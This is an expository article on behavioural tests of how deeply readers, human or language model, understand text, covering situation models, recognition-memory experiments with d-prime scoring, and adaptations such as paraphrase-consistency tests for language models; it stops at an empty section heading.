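# Behavioural tests for the depth of language understanding

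## Surface meaning and a model of the situation

Behavioural tests for the depth of language understanding measure what a reader can do after taking in a text. The reader may be a person or a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In some tests, the reader has to recognise a sentence. Others check whether the reader can say where an object has ended up, or whether the reader notices a contradiction placed in the text. Researchers use the results to judge whether the reader has represented what the text describes or only the language in it. Psychologists were running such experiments on people by the early 1970s, long before programs could write fluent paragraphs.

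Take a story of three sentences:

> Ana dropped the shed key into a blue tin on the kitchen shelf. While she was out, her brother carried the tin down to the cellar. Ana came home and went straight to the shelf.

The *surface form* of this story is its exact words and syntax, such as "dropped" rather than "put", and "the shed key" rather than "the key to the shed". According to Graesser and Zwaan, readers usually retain the surface form of only the clause they have just processed.

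The *textbase* is the set of propositions the story states, regardless of their wording: Ana dropped the key into the tin, the tin was on the shelf, the brother carried the tin to the cellar, Ana went to the shelf. It also includes a few inferences that connect the sentences, such as that "she" is Ana and that there is only one tin.

A *situation model* represents the people, things, places, times and causes that a story describes. In a situation model of this story, the key is in the cellar. None of the three sentences contains that fact, but the reader works it out from knowing that a thing inside a tin moves with the tin. The reader also knows that Ana expects to find the key in the kitchen, and probably guesses that she wants to get into the shed.

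In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the need for this last level with a textbook passage on the heart. The passage explains that blood can flow from the atria (the upper chambers) down into the ventricles (the lower ones) through valves that open in one direction, like trapdoors. A reader with only a correct textbase can repeat the passage and say that it is about valves, but cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works, because those require the layout of the chambers, which has to come from memory. Kintsch and Rawson caution that the levels are kinds of information, which the mind need not store separately.

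### What changed in 1983

In *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) report that until the early 1980s many cognitive psychologists, perhaps most, thought of comprehension as building and retrieving a representation of the text itself. They credit two 1983 books with changing this view. In *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch placed a situation model alongside the textbase. They defined it, in a passage Gernsbacher quotes, as "the cognitive representation of the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. In *Mental Models*, Philip Johnson-Laird held more broadly that people build such models from perception and imagination as well as from language. In his terms, a situation model is a mental model built from language.

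Both books kept the representation of the text, but the theory now treated language as a set of instructions for building a representation of the situation. Researchers could then study the more specific question of how readers build a coherent representation of the situation.

A deliberately odd text by Samet and Schank, reprinted by Zwaan and Radvansky, shows why the extra level is needed. Two fishmongers in a Danish town exchange blows. One of them, Anders, has a cousin in prison and is twice the cousin's age. Anders was living in Italy at the time of a first conviction, his wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before it, but together they describe no single situation, so a reader can link all the propositions without understanding anything in particular.

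Zwaan and Radvansky also cite a study by Schneider and Körkel, who gave schoolchildren a text about a soccer match. Third-graders who knew the game well recalled 54% of the ideas in it, while seventh-graders who did not know it recalled 42%. Zwaan and Radvansky take this to mean that the younger children could build a situation model from knowledge they already had. That seems plausible to me, though knowing soccer vocabulary would also help recall.

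Johnson-Laird had already contrasted a model with a set of remembered propositions in a short conference paper, *The Form and Function of Mental Models* (1981). Suppose you are lost in the maze at Hampton Court and come to a turning you recognise. You might remember that going right last time led down an alley to a dead end, so this time you go left. Or you might remember advice that the way out is to turn left at every opportunity, and go left for that reason. The first method uses a model of the maze and the second uses a verbal proposition, but an observer would see the same left turn. To tell the methods apart, the observer would have to ask you something else, such as the shortest way back to a bench you passed ten minutes ago.

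Johnson-Laird had behavioural evidence for the distinction. With Kannan Mani he found that the two kinds of representation leave different traces in memory. He also predicted that people would make more errors in logical reasoning when a problem required more models. In one experiment, 20 students drew conclusions from pairs of premises. They gave the valid conclusion 92% of the time when one model was enough, 46% when they needed two and 28% when they needed three. The trend held in three further experiments, one of them with children. It fits his theory well, although a rival theory could also predict it if problems that need more models also take more rule-following steps.

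### Shallow and deep understanding

Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) discuss the same distinction from the perspective of neuroscience in *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* They define *shallow understanding* as a representation of the input that relies only on knowledge of how people use language. The reader recognises words and constructions, works out how they fit together, and combines them into a representation abstract enough to stay the same across paraphrases and even languages. *Deep understanding* means building rich mental models of the people, objects, places and situations the language describes. These models may draw on world knowledge, personal memories, perception and movement.

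"Shallow" understanding therefore includes more than the everyday word suggests. A shallow reader of Ana's story may know that "put" would work as well as "dropped". In the older vocabulary, the boundary between shallow and deep understanding falls roughly between the textbase and the situation model. The boundary is only rough because patterns of language use carry much information about the world, and Casto and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on which meanings those patterns can capture by themselves.

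The brain's core language system is a network of frontal and temporal areas in the left hemisphere. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe it as strongly interconnected, selective for language, and the same whether the language is spoken or written. Casto and colleagues argue that this system yields only shallow understanding, and that deep understanding requires *exportation*, the transfer of information to other systems, including those that model minds, objects and places. In Ana's story, regions that deal with other people's thoughts would handle her mistaken belief about the key, regions for physical reasoning would handle the tin and its contents, and regions for navigation would handle the route from the kitchen to the cellar.

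Part of the argument is that the language system seems insensitive to whether a sentence makes sense. It responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Severe damage to the system can also leave a person's grasp of concepts intact. The damage evidence seems stronger to me, since the overall size of a brain response is a coarse guide to what it represents.

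Evidence that information is exported varies considerably between systems. It is clearest for thinking about minds. The right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region, responds strongly when people read a passage about someone's beliefs, even when nobody asks them a question, but does not respond to a logically similar passage that calls for a physical inference. The evidence is growing for physical reasoning and preliminary for places, and some studies have looked for exportation and found none.

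Casto and colleagues hold that deep understanding requires activity outside the language system, but they grant that this activity may not be sufficient. A listener can try to build a model from an unclear description, with all the right regions active, and fail. Brain scans alone therefore cannot show that someone has understood, and researchers have not agreed on any behavioural test of how deeply a person has understood a text, as Casto and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, nobody can falsify their hypothesis, because refuting it would require identifying a reader who understands deeply without exporting information from the language system. They suggest that education researchers, who now have to work out what students understand when AI can write their essays, may supply part of the answer.

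The gap matters just as much for language models. Casto and colleagues cite early models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, as the clearest examples of systems that process language only shallowly. They are more cautious about later models. Some models trained on text alone have developed separate internal specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking, somewhat as the brain has. Tests are needed to find out whether those models understand anything deeply, and interpreting the results requires some knowledge of how the models produce an answer.

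### How a language model answers

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. To turn these scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model can then write text by choosing a token, adding it to the end and repeating the process.

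The same numbers let an experimenter test a model without asking it anything. Give it Ana's story followed by "The key is now in the", and compare the probability of "cellar" with that of "kitchen". For a continuation of several tokens, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each calculated with the earlier ones in place, or equivalently adds up their logarithms. Longer continuations tend to lose on this measure simply because they contain more tokens. Some researchers therefore use *perplexity*, which averages over the length N:

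perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token given the tokens before it) )

Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to the model. Comparing continuations by perplexity can give a different result from comparing them by the product of their token probabilities. Suppose one continuation has two tokens with probability 0.1 each, and another has three with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Both products are 0.01, but the perplexities are 10 and about 4.6, so the second continuation ranks higher by perplexity.

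Reading an answer off the probabilities in this way is an *implicit* task, while asking the question outright and marking the reply is an *explicit* one. How well a model does on each depends heavily on its training. A *base model* has learned only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with another question. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses. Developers usually add a stage in which people choose the better of two responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

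In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) compared the two kinds of model on stories much like Ana's. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, instruction tuning raised accuracy on explicit questions by as much as 52 percentage points. It did not improve implicit accuracy, which fell from 88.5% to 78.0% in the smallest model. They conclude that the tuning helps a model express what it has tracked but does not improve the tracking. If they are right, a base model's failure on an explicit question is very weak evidence about its understanding.

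The probabilities a model assigns to statements may not show what it "really" knows. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, give reasons for caution. They took ten sets of multiple-choice questions and turned every answer option into a plain statement. They tested 95 models on these statements, and a model scored a point if the true statement had the lowest perplexity. They also asked the models the original questions directly. Small models often did better on the statements than on the questions. As model size increased, accuracy on the questions rose steeply and overtook accuracy on the statements, which rose only slowly. With instruction tuning, this happened at smaller sizes.

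In a preliminary control on 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues scored the probabilities of the answer options with the question and all the options included in the input. Those scores followed the pattern of the direct answers. The divergence therefore seems to depend on whether the input includes the question when the model ranks the options, and does not come from reading probabilities in itself. One weakness of the statement scores is that they shift with the wording of the statements, and the gap between a model's first and second choices was usually close to zero. A result from either method needs a note of the method used and the kind of model tested.

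### The task for a test

A test of depth has to find a behaviour that a situation model produces and a shallow representation does not. In Ana's story, asking where Ana will look for the key fails to do this. The correct answer is "on the shelf", but "shelf" is also the last word of the story, so a reader who just repeats the last place mentioned will answer correctly. Asking where the key is now works better, because that reader will answer wrongly. However, a reader could still answer correctly by finding the sentence in which somebody moves something and copying the destination. To rule out this shortcut, the experimenter can write a second version in which the brother tips the key out on to the kitchen table before he takes the tin away.

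Some questions can also be answered from general knowledge, without a model of the situation. Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish a situation model, which represents one particular visit to a restaurant, from a *schema*, which represents how restaurant visits usually go. If the waiter in a story brings the bill after the meal, the schema is enough to answer a question about when the bill came. To test for a situation model, the story has to depart from what usually happens, and the answer has to depend on that departure.

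It is harder to exclude the possibility that a reader used rules instead of a model. *What are mental models?*, a page on a website devoted to Johnson-Laird's theory, argues that a model can be scanned to discover that the table is under the ball, but a proposition such as onTop(ball, table) cannot, because it is a string of symbols. That is true of the proposition alone, but if there is also a rule that whatever has something on top of it is underneath that thing, the conclusion follows without a model. Kintsch and Rawson make the same point about a turtle on a log with a fish swimming below. A reader may "see" that the turtle is above the fish, or may derive it from a rule about above and under.

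If a reader had enough rules about containers, movement and belief, and applied them after every sentence to keep track of where everything was, I would find it hard to say what that reader lacked. Casto and colleagues do not require situation models to be picture-like either, since their main claims hold whether the representations outside the language system are symbolic or continuous. Behaviour can show that a reader keeps an up-to-date account of the situation and connects it to other knowledge, but it is much less able to show what form that account takes.

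Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because people who can build situation models often don't, for instance when half-listening to a spouse talk about the day. One wrong answer about Ana's key may show only that the reader was not paying attention, so a language model's score means little until people have taken the same test under similar conditions.

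## Memory tests that separate wording, meaning and situation

If people remember the scene a sentence describes as well as its words, they should mistake a new sentence for one they have heard if both describe the same scene. Bransford, Barclay and Franks tested this prediction in 1972. Their listeners heard sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them." In a later recognition test, listeners had to pick out the sentences they had heard. They often mistook a new version ending in "beneath it" for the original. They rarely made this mistake when the turtles in the original sentence had rested *beside* the log.

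Replacing "them" with "it" changes the wording by the same amount whether the turtles are on the log or beside it. Zwaan and Radvansky note that the propositions also change equally. If the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims beneath them also swims beneath the log, so both sentences fit the same scene. If the turtles are beside the log, the sentences describe different scenes, because the fish is under the turtles in one and under the log in the other.

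Radvansky, Gerard and colleagues (1990), in *Younger and Older Adults' Use of Mental Models*, measured the size of such an effect with different sentences, adapted from Alan Garnham's earlier work. In one pair, a girl has a pedicure either "at the podiatrist's" or "by the podiatrist", which normally means the same event. In a second pair, the girl's handbag is stolen, and the same change of ending matters because only "by the podiatrist" makes the podiatrist the thief. Sixteen younger and 16 older adults heard one sentence from each set of four and later had to choose it from the whole set. They mistakenly picked the other sentence in the pair 38.8% of the time when both sentences fitted one situation, and 21.4% when they did not. Both age groups showed the same pattern.

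Situation models may not explain all of this sizeable difference. A theft by a podiatrist is stranger than a pedicure, and people may remember the wording of strange sentences better. The listeners also had to rate how easily they could imagine each situation, and Radvansky and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged the listeners to build situation models.

It is less certain whether people build spatial models without such a push. Jahn (2004) revisited the design of Bransford, Barclay and Franks in four experiments. In the first, the original effect appeared only when the text signalled that the spatial relations mattered causally. FORRT's *Sentence memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1972 study. Rachev registered that attempt in Bulgaria in 2025 and found no significant effect. The atlas classes the outcome as uninformative,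 so it neither supports the original result nor does much to refute it. It seems safest to say that people can form a spatial model from a single sentence and tend to do so when the layout matters to them.

### Four kinds of test sentence

In *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986) devised a way to estimate from one recognition test how much a reader relies on wording, on propositions and on the situation, which the turtle experiment cannot do. They wrote a 742-word introduction to the programming language LISP and gave it to students who knew nothing about the language. Half the students expected to write a summary afterwards, and the other half expected to write and check LISP expressions.

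In the first experiment, with 64 students, those who expected to write a summary read for 407 seconds on average and spent the most time per word on the introduction, outline and closing summary. Those who expected to program read for 326 seconds and spent the most time per word on the paragraphs that introduced the basic concepts of LISP.

In the second experiment, another 64 students studied the manual for nine minutes each and then took the recognition test. They had to say whether each test sentence had appeared word for word in the manual. Twenty sentences from the manual served as originals, and Schmalhofer and Glavanov wrote three altered versions of each. One original concerned the atom PSY100 (an atom is a basic item of LISP data):

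| Type | Test sentence | Same wording | Same proposition | Correct in LISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paraphrase | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral. | no | yes | yes |
| Meaning changed | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter. | no | no | yes |
| Incorrect | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot. | no | no | no |

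Each student saw one version of each sentence, with five of each type. The right answer was "no" for every version except the original, so the test depends on students' mistakes. A student who accepts the paraphrase probably remembers the proposition but not the wording. A student who accepts "begins with a letter" may be relying on its being true of PSY100, although it wasn't in that sentence of the manual.

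Neighbouring types in the table differ, at least by design, in one respect only. The method therefore compares the proportion of "yes" answers to one type with the proportion for the next, using d′ (d-prime), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart:

surface form: d′ = z(original) − z(paraphrase)

textbase: d′ = z(paraphrase) − z(meaning changed)

situation model: d′ = z(meaning changed) − z(incorrect)

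Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1.

Researchers use z because some people say "yes" more readily than others. Suppose every test sentence produces some feeling of familiarity, and the reader says "yes" when it exceeds a threshold c. If familiarity for one type follows a bell curve with mean μ₁ and a standard deviation of 1, then z of the yes rate is μ₁ − c. For the next type it is μ₂ − c. Subtracting one from the other removes c and leaves μ₁ − μ₂, the distance between the two means. The calculation assumes that familiarity varies equally for both types.

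A hypothetical reader says "yes" to 90% of originals, 70% of paraphrases, 50% of meaning-changed sentences and 20% of incorrect ones. The z values are 1.28, 0.52, 0 and −0.84, so d′ is about 0.76 for the surface form, 0.52 for the textbase and 0.84 for the situation model. A second reader with the same memory but a lower threshold for saying "yes" might do so for 96%, 85%, 69% and 37%. All four rates are higher, but the three d′ values are the same apart from rounding.

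A reader with no situation model, by contrast, might accept 90% of originals, 70% of paraphrases, and 30% of both meaning-changed and incorrect sentences. The surface d′ is again 0.76 and the textbase d′ is 1.05, but the situation d′ is zero because this reader accepts true and false sentences equally often when the manual didn't state them. The reader could still score well on a test that asked only what the manual had said.

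### What the manual's readers remembered

In Experiment 3, Schmalhofer and Glavanov repeated the test with 64 new students and had them work on an unrelated text for 15 minutes between studying and testing. In Experiments 2 and 3, students responded to each test sentence repeatedly, at two-second intervals, so the experimenters could follow each judgement as it formed. The table gives the proportion of "yes" answers after students had had time to settle on an answer, from five seconds on in Experiment 2 and at 11 seconds in Experiment 3.

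| Experiment and expected task | Original | Paraphrase | Meaning changed | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, summary | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.489 | 0.165 |
| 2, programming | 0.760 | 0.636 | 0.564 | 0.161 |
| 3, summary | 0.800 | 0.651 | 0.430 | 0.150 |
| 3, programming | 0.813 | 0.730 | 0.552 | 0.106 |

The largest drop always comes at the last step, from true sentences to false ones. In Experiment 2 the summary group had a mean d′ of −0.10 for the surface form, 0.84 for the textbase and 1.15 for the situation model. The programming group had 0.38, 0.25 and 1.42. These are averages of the students' individual values, and the pooled proportions in the table give somewhat different numbers, such as 0.95 and 1.15 for the situation model. Students who expected to summarise remembered more of the propositions, while those who expected to program were better at telling true sentences from false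 ones.

The programming group's better memory for wording was a surprise. Schmalhofer and Glavanov suspected that these students had studied the examples more closely and still had some of them in short-term memory when the test began. The 15-minute task in Experiment 3 was meant to clear short-term memory, and after it neither group showed reliable memory for wording. Schmalhofer and Glavanov fitted a curve to the d′ values over time to estimate the level at which each would settle. For the textbase, these levels were 0.81 in the summary group and 0.63 in the programming group, which was not a reliable difference. For the situation model, they were 1.20 in the summary group and 1.74 in the programming group.

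In both groups, the situation mattered most, even though the question was about exact wording. The evidence that a reader's goal changes how much each level matters is weaker, because the interaction between goal and level of representation was only marginally significant when Schmalhofer and Glavanov analysed Experiments 2 and 3 together. They also report no results from a programming task, so tests of problem solving after reading would be needed to show whether a higher situation d′ goes with better programs.

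Three seconds after a test sentence appeared in Experiment 3, the summary group accepted 71% of paraphrases, 64% of meaning-changed sentences and 33% of incorrect ones. They could apparently tell that a sentence was false before they could tell whether the manual had stated it. Schmalhofer and Glavanov conclude that readers access situational information faster than propositions.

A flaw in the materials affects all these situation scores. The meaning-changed sentence keeps PSY100, while the incorrect one contains PSY.100. The experimenters chose alterations that are hard to notice, but a student who did notice the dot could reject the sentence by remembering how the example looked. The manual also said that another string, BIO.-200, was not a legal atom because it contained a dot. A student who had stored only that statement could reject a "legal atom" with a dot in it. The last d′ can therefore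 include some memory for wording and propositions, and it may overstate the contribution of a situation model.

Schmalhofer and Glavanov discuss a more general objection, based on Lynne Reder's account of memory. Readers may store only propositions and, when a test sentence matches none of them, judge its plausibility on the spot. They would then accept true sentences more often than false ones without having built a model as they read. Schmalhofer and Glavanov reply that the programming group would have had to store more propositions about the details of LISP, but its textbase score in Experiment 2 was lower. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on one experiment, because the groups' textbase scores did not differ reliably in Experiment 3.

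Results from readers with different knowledge give the situation score some independent support. *Distinct Characteristics of Verbatim, Propositional and Situational Representations in Text Comprehension* (Schmalhofer, 1984), an earlier conference report, describes a fourth experiment, which compared people with and without programming knowledge. Both groups remembered the manual by its meaning, but only those with programming knowledge also learned general facts about LISP from it. The report gives no figures for this experiment, and the result is hard to reconcile with the beginners' high situation scores in the other two experiments.

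A different kind of measurement would help to settle what the scores mean. *The influence of situation models on the free recall of narrative texts*, a dissertation from Purdue University, used instructions much like those for the LISP manual. Some readers prepared to write a summary, and others tried to connect a narrative with what they already knew. The dissertation reports that sentence recognition and map drawing both separated the groups as intended. Readers in the second group also recalled more spatial information, and more details that fitted the situation but had never appeared in the text. Map drawing depends much less on the look of a test sentence, so the agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the recognition results don't depend on that alone.

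### Choosing one word from two

Another way to deal with the unwanted cues is to change a single word and keep the rest of the sentence fixed. Fletcher and Chrysler did this in 1990, and *Modeling Multiple Levels of Text Representation* (Frank, Koppen and colleagues, 2007) calls their experiments compelling evidence for three levels. Each short story in the experiments put five objects in order. In one, George collects art treasures. His Persian rug is the cheapest, followed by a painting at $12,000, a necklace at $13,500, a Ming vase and a Greek statue. The story uses "rug" and "carpet" for the same object and says that George's wife was angry to learn that the necklace cost more than the carpet.

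After ten such stories, readers saw that sentence without its last word and had to choose between two endings. The correct ending was always "carpet", and the alternative decided which level the choice tested:

- "Rug" means the same, so only memory for the surface form can help.
- "Painting" makes a different proposition, but one that is true in the story, because the necklace cost more than the painting as well.
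- "Vase" makes a proposition that is false in the story.

Readers did better than chance with "rug", better still with "painting" and best with "vase". They had to choose one of two words, so a general readiness to say "yes" could not affect the result. "Painting" and "vase" are about equally unlike "carpet" as words, so this test controls for wording much better than the LISP test does.

Even here, a reader could reject "vase" without ranking the five objects by price. According to the story, the vase and the statue are George's most expensive treasures, so anyone who remembers that line can conclude that the necklace did not cost more than the vase. A stricter version would use two objects that readers can rank only by combining several comparisons from different parts of the story.

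Teachers and reading researchers use a related test called the sentence verification technique, which James Royer and his colleagues introduced in 1979. A reader studies a passage and then judges a mixture of original sentences, paraphrases, sentences in which a changed word or two alters the meaning, and new sentences on a similar theme. The reader should answer "old" to the originals and paraphrases, because their meaning was in the passage, and "new" to the rest. The technique is easy to apply to almost any passage, and it shows whether someone has taken in what the passage said. It tests whether readers can tell a paraphrase from a change in meaning, so a reader with a complete textbase and no situation model could get full marks.

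### Forgetting over four days

If the three levels are distinct kinds of memory, they might fade at different speeds. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses an experiment by co-author Susan Zimny that tested this. Zimny wrote 18 texts of 150 to 200 words about familiar sequences of events, such as going to the movies. The test sentences included originals, paraphrases, inferences that readers reliably draw, new sentences that suited the context and new sentences that did not. Each text had three versions, so the same test sentence could be an original for one reader, a paraphrase for another and an inference for a third. One group took the test immediately, and others took it after 40 minutes, two days or four days.

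People became much more willing to say "yes" as the delay grew. On the immediate test they accepted only sentences they felt sure of, but after four days they needed much less evidence. Because this would have made raw yes rates misleading, Kintsch and colleagues converted them to d′, with the unrelated sentences as a baseline, and then took differences between neighbouring types as in the LISP study. They found memory for the surface form only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase started strong and declined, but was still above zero after four days. Memory for the situation stayed high throughout.

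We would expect this pattern from three separate kinds of memory, and it also explains why people are so poor at reporting exact words. Kintsch and colleagues warn that rates of forgetting depend on the material and the task. Other experiments have found that people can remember wording for a long time and can forget situations.

The lack of forgetting at the situation level could also have a less interesting explanation. Zimny chose routine events because researchers can predict what model readers will build from them. But someone who remembers after four days only that Nick went to the movies can still accept "Nick wanted to see a film", since people who go to the movies generally do. A schema, or general knowledge of such outings, would therefore give the same result as a lasting model of Nick's evening. Only test sentences about departures from routine could distinguish the two.

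Kintsch and colleagues also built a computer model to show how a single yes-or-no answer can depend on all three levels. It represents the first two sentences about Nick as a network of 38 linked elements for words, propositions and parts of the situation. A test sentence connects to the network through any elements it shares with the story. Activation spreads along the links, and the total that reaches the test sentence represents its familiarity. A phrase from the story, "He looked at the newspaper", receives 347 units. The paraphrase "Nick studied the newspaper" receives 300, the inference "Nick wanted to see a film" 256, and "Nick went swimming" 153. People's rates of answering yes fall in the same order. But the model has many adjustable numbers, and Kintsch and colleagues acknowledge that its close fit to the data may partly reflect how they built it.

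One example from Kintsch and colleagues points to a general problem with inference items. "Nick wore pants" follows from the story more surely than "Nick bought the newspaper", but in the network it gains no more activation than "Nick went swimming". Kintsch and colleagues expect people to respond as the network does. So a reader may reject a sentence that is certainly true of the situation because nothing in the story brought it to mind. The score for the situation model therefore depends on which inferences the experimenter chooses.

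Their second set of data comes from an experiment by Schmalhofer, Boschert and Kühn that compared novices with experts. The 39 participants read short texts about LISP, a programming language none of them knew. Half had no programming experience, and the others were proficient in Pascal, so they already understood what a function is. This time they judged whether each test sentence was true. Both groups did equally well on sentences taken from the text, eventually accepting 93% and 94% of them.

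Novices and experts differed on true inferences. The text said that the function FIRST extracts the first item from a combined expression, and one inference was that FIRST produces a single item. Novices tended to accept such sentences at first, but accepted fewer with more time to think. Experts initially accepted fewer than novices did, but accepted more as time went on and ended up accepting more than the novices. Kintsch and colleagues suggest that novices judged the sentences by their resemblance to the text, which takes little time, while experts also consulted a situation model, which takes longer.

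This is some of the better evidence that the levels are separable, because the two groups knew the text equally well but differed in how often they accepted true inferences from it. The analysis uses only the yes rates for those inferences, without the false sentences needed to calculate a d′. A general readiness to say "yes" is still an unlikely explanation, because it should have separated the groups on the original sentences too. The experts' slow rise seems at odds with the LISP manual study, where situational information became available first. One possible reason is that a single mismatch can be enough to spot a false sentence, whereas confirming a new inference requires fitting all its parts together.

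### When a plausible sentence earns a "yes"

People may say "yes" to a sentence because it sounds right, whatever the text said. The recognition methods described so far cannot easily separate that kind of answer from one based on a situation model, since true sentences usually sound right. Schroeder, Richter and Hoever (2008), in *Getting a picture that is both accurate and stable*, replaced the single recognition judgement with three questions about each test sentence:

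1. Did the text state this explicitly?
2. Does it match the contents of the text?
3. Is it convincing?

Seventy psychology students read two textbook chapters of around 4,000 words each, on attraction between people and on smoking. The experimenters had introduced a reasoning error into 30 sentences in each chapter. For example, one original sentence said that children develop a positive attitude to smoking if their father shows how much he enjoys a cigarette after dinner. The faulty version reversed cause and effect, so that the children's attitude led the father to show his enjoyment. The test sentences were paraphrases and inferences based on sound and faulty sentences, along with distractors on related topics.

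Schroeder and colleagues analysed the answers with a model that separates memory from guessing. In the model's simplest form, the probability of a "yes" is s + (1 − s)g, where s is the probability that the reader has the information in the situation model and g is the probability of guessing "yes" without it. They estimated g from answers to the distractors, which belonged to neither chapter.

Plausibility had almost no effect on the first question for paraphrases. The estimated probability that a paraphrase was in the textbase was 0.62 for plausible sentences and 0.59 for implausible ones. Plausibility had a much larger effect on the second question. For paraphrases that readers did not recognise as stated, s was 0.53 for plausible sentences and 0.26 for implausible ones. The corresponding figures for inferences were 0.49 and 0.17.

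Schroeder and colleagues interpret this as evidence that readers check claims as they read and keep weakly supported ones out of the situation model. However, the distractors were all plausible, and people probably guess "yes" less often on implausible sentences, so g may be too high for those sentences and s too low. With g at 0.21, an s of 0.26 implies that readers said "yes" to about 41% of the unrecognised implausible paraphrases. Even if none of those answers were guesses, s would be 0.41, which is still below 0.53, so guessing could account for only part of the difference.

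Conversely, readers were more likely to find a claim convincing once they had accepted it as part of the situation. A "yes" in an ordinary recognition test may therefore reflect memory for the statement, its fit with the situation or its plausibility, and these affect one another. Schroeder and colleagues recommend assessing the textbase and the situation model with separate questions, which seems right for any reader and essential for a language model.

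### Testing a language model that can still see the text

All these methods depend on forgetting. Someone who remembered the LISP manual perfectly would accept every original sentence and reject everything else, so the test would not show whether they understood LISP. A modern language model with the manual in its input is in nearly the same position. It can draw directly on any earlier part of the input, so it can compare a test sentence with the manual word by word, even after 15 minutes' worth of unrelated text.

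Suppose such a model says "yes" to 99% of originals and 1% of each other type. Its surface d′ is 4.65, and its other two d′ scores are zero. On the standard reading of these scores, the model has neither a textbase nor a situation model. A simple string-matching program would get the same scores, but so would a model that understood the manual thoroughly and followed the instruction to accept only exact wording.

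Changing the question changes which level gets the whole score. If the question is whether the manual says something, in whatever words, the same model might accept 99% of originals and paraphrases and 1% of the rest, giving a d′ of 4.65 for the textbase and zero for the other levels. If the question is whether each sentence is correct in LISP, the model might accept everything except the incorrect sentences, and the situation model would then have the d′ of 4.65. People's imperfect memory makes one question draw on several levels at once, but the profile of a model that can look everything up depends mostly on which question the experimenter asked.

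The obvious remedy is to remove the text before the test, but this is hard to do in a way that resembles human reading. An experimenter could train the model further on the manual, then test it without the manual in its input. With too little training, the model may learn nothing from it, and with too much, it may be able to recite it. The model could instead write notes and take the test with only those, but that would test the notes, and a good summary might contain the answers.

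Leaving the text in place and giving up on measuring memory is more practical. An adapted test would ask separately whether the manual states a sentence and whether the sentence is correct, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their readers. The first question tests the textbase, which researchers also test in models by rewording a question and checking whether the answer stays the same. The second tests understanding of the situation, but the materials need several changes to make its results meaningful.

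LISP is unsuitable because a model may have learned its rules in training and could mark PSY.100 as illegal without reading the manual. The manual should instead describe an invented notation, in two versions, so that the same test sentence is correct under one and incorrect under the other. A model that judges by how plausible a sentence sounds, or by an odd-looking string, will give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Each answer should depend on at least two rules from different parts of the manual, so that the model cannot answer from a single line. The experimenter can also ask the questions without a manual, in which case the model should do no better than chance.

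A yes rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, and a capable model will often produce such a rate. The probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" give a finer measure. The experimenter can take the logarithm of their ratio for each test sentence, then calculate d′ by dividing the difference between the average log ratios for two sentence types by their common standard deviation. Running the same model again does not add a new reader, as recruiting another student does, so the variation has to come from many different manuals.

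People who take this version for comparison should have the manual open, since the published results for human readers come from closed-book tests.

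## Paraphrases and small changes of meaning

A test for a model that can still see the text can't depend on forgetting. One option is to vary the wording and compare the answers. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) treats two texts as paraphrases if they have the same meaning, whatever their words and structure. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" have no words in common but give the same advice. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" is a *minimal change*, which keeps nearly all the wording but reverses the advice.

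If a model follows meaning, its answer to a question should stay the same after a paraphrase and change after a minimal change that alters the right answer. Each half of the test has its own score:

paraphrase consistency = pairs of equivalent wordings that get the same answer ÷ all such pairs

sensitivity = minimal changes after which the answer changes ÷ all minimal changes

Suppose the question is "Does Ben owe Carla money?" and three answerers each see five texts. The first always says yes. The second says yes whenever the text contains "Ben", "Carla" and some form of "owe". The third answers according to what the text means.

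| Text | Type | Always yes | Keywords | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben owes Carla ten euros. | original | yes | yes | yes |
| What Ben owes Carla is ten euros. | paraphrase | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben has yet to repay the ten euros he borrowed from Carla. | paraphrase | yes | no | yes |
| Carla owes Ben ten euros. | minimal change | yes | yes | no |
| Ben lent Carla ten euros. | minimal change | yes | no | no |
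| **Consistency** | | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| **Sensitivity** | | 0/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |

The first two answerers are each right about three of the five texts, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. The choice of edits also affects the results. If the test used only the original and the second and fourth texts, the keyword matcher would look fully consistent and completely insensitive.

Neither score depends on whether the answers are correct. A model that got all five texts wrong would score as well on both as the one that follows meaning. Many researchers therefore give credit for a pair only if both answers are correct. Random yes-or-no guessing scores about 50% on consistency and on sensitivity, but only 25% when both answers must be correct.

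### Steady averages and changing answers

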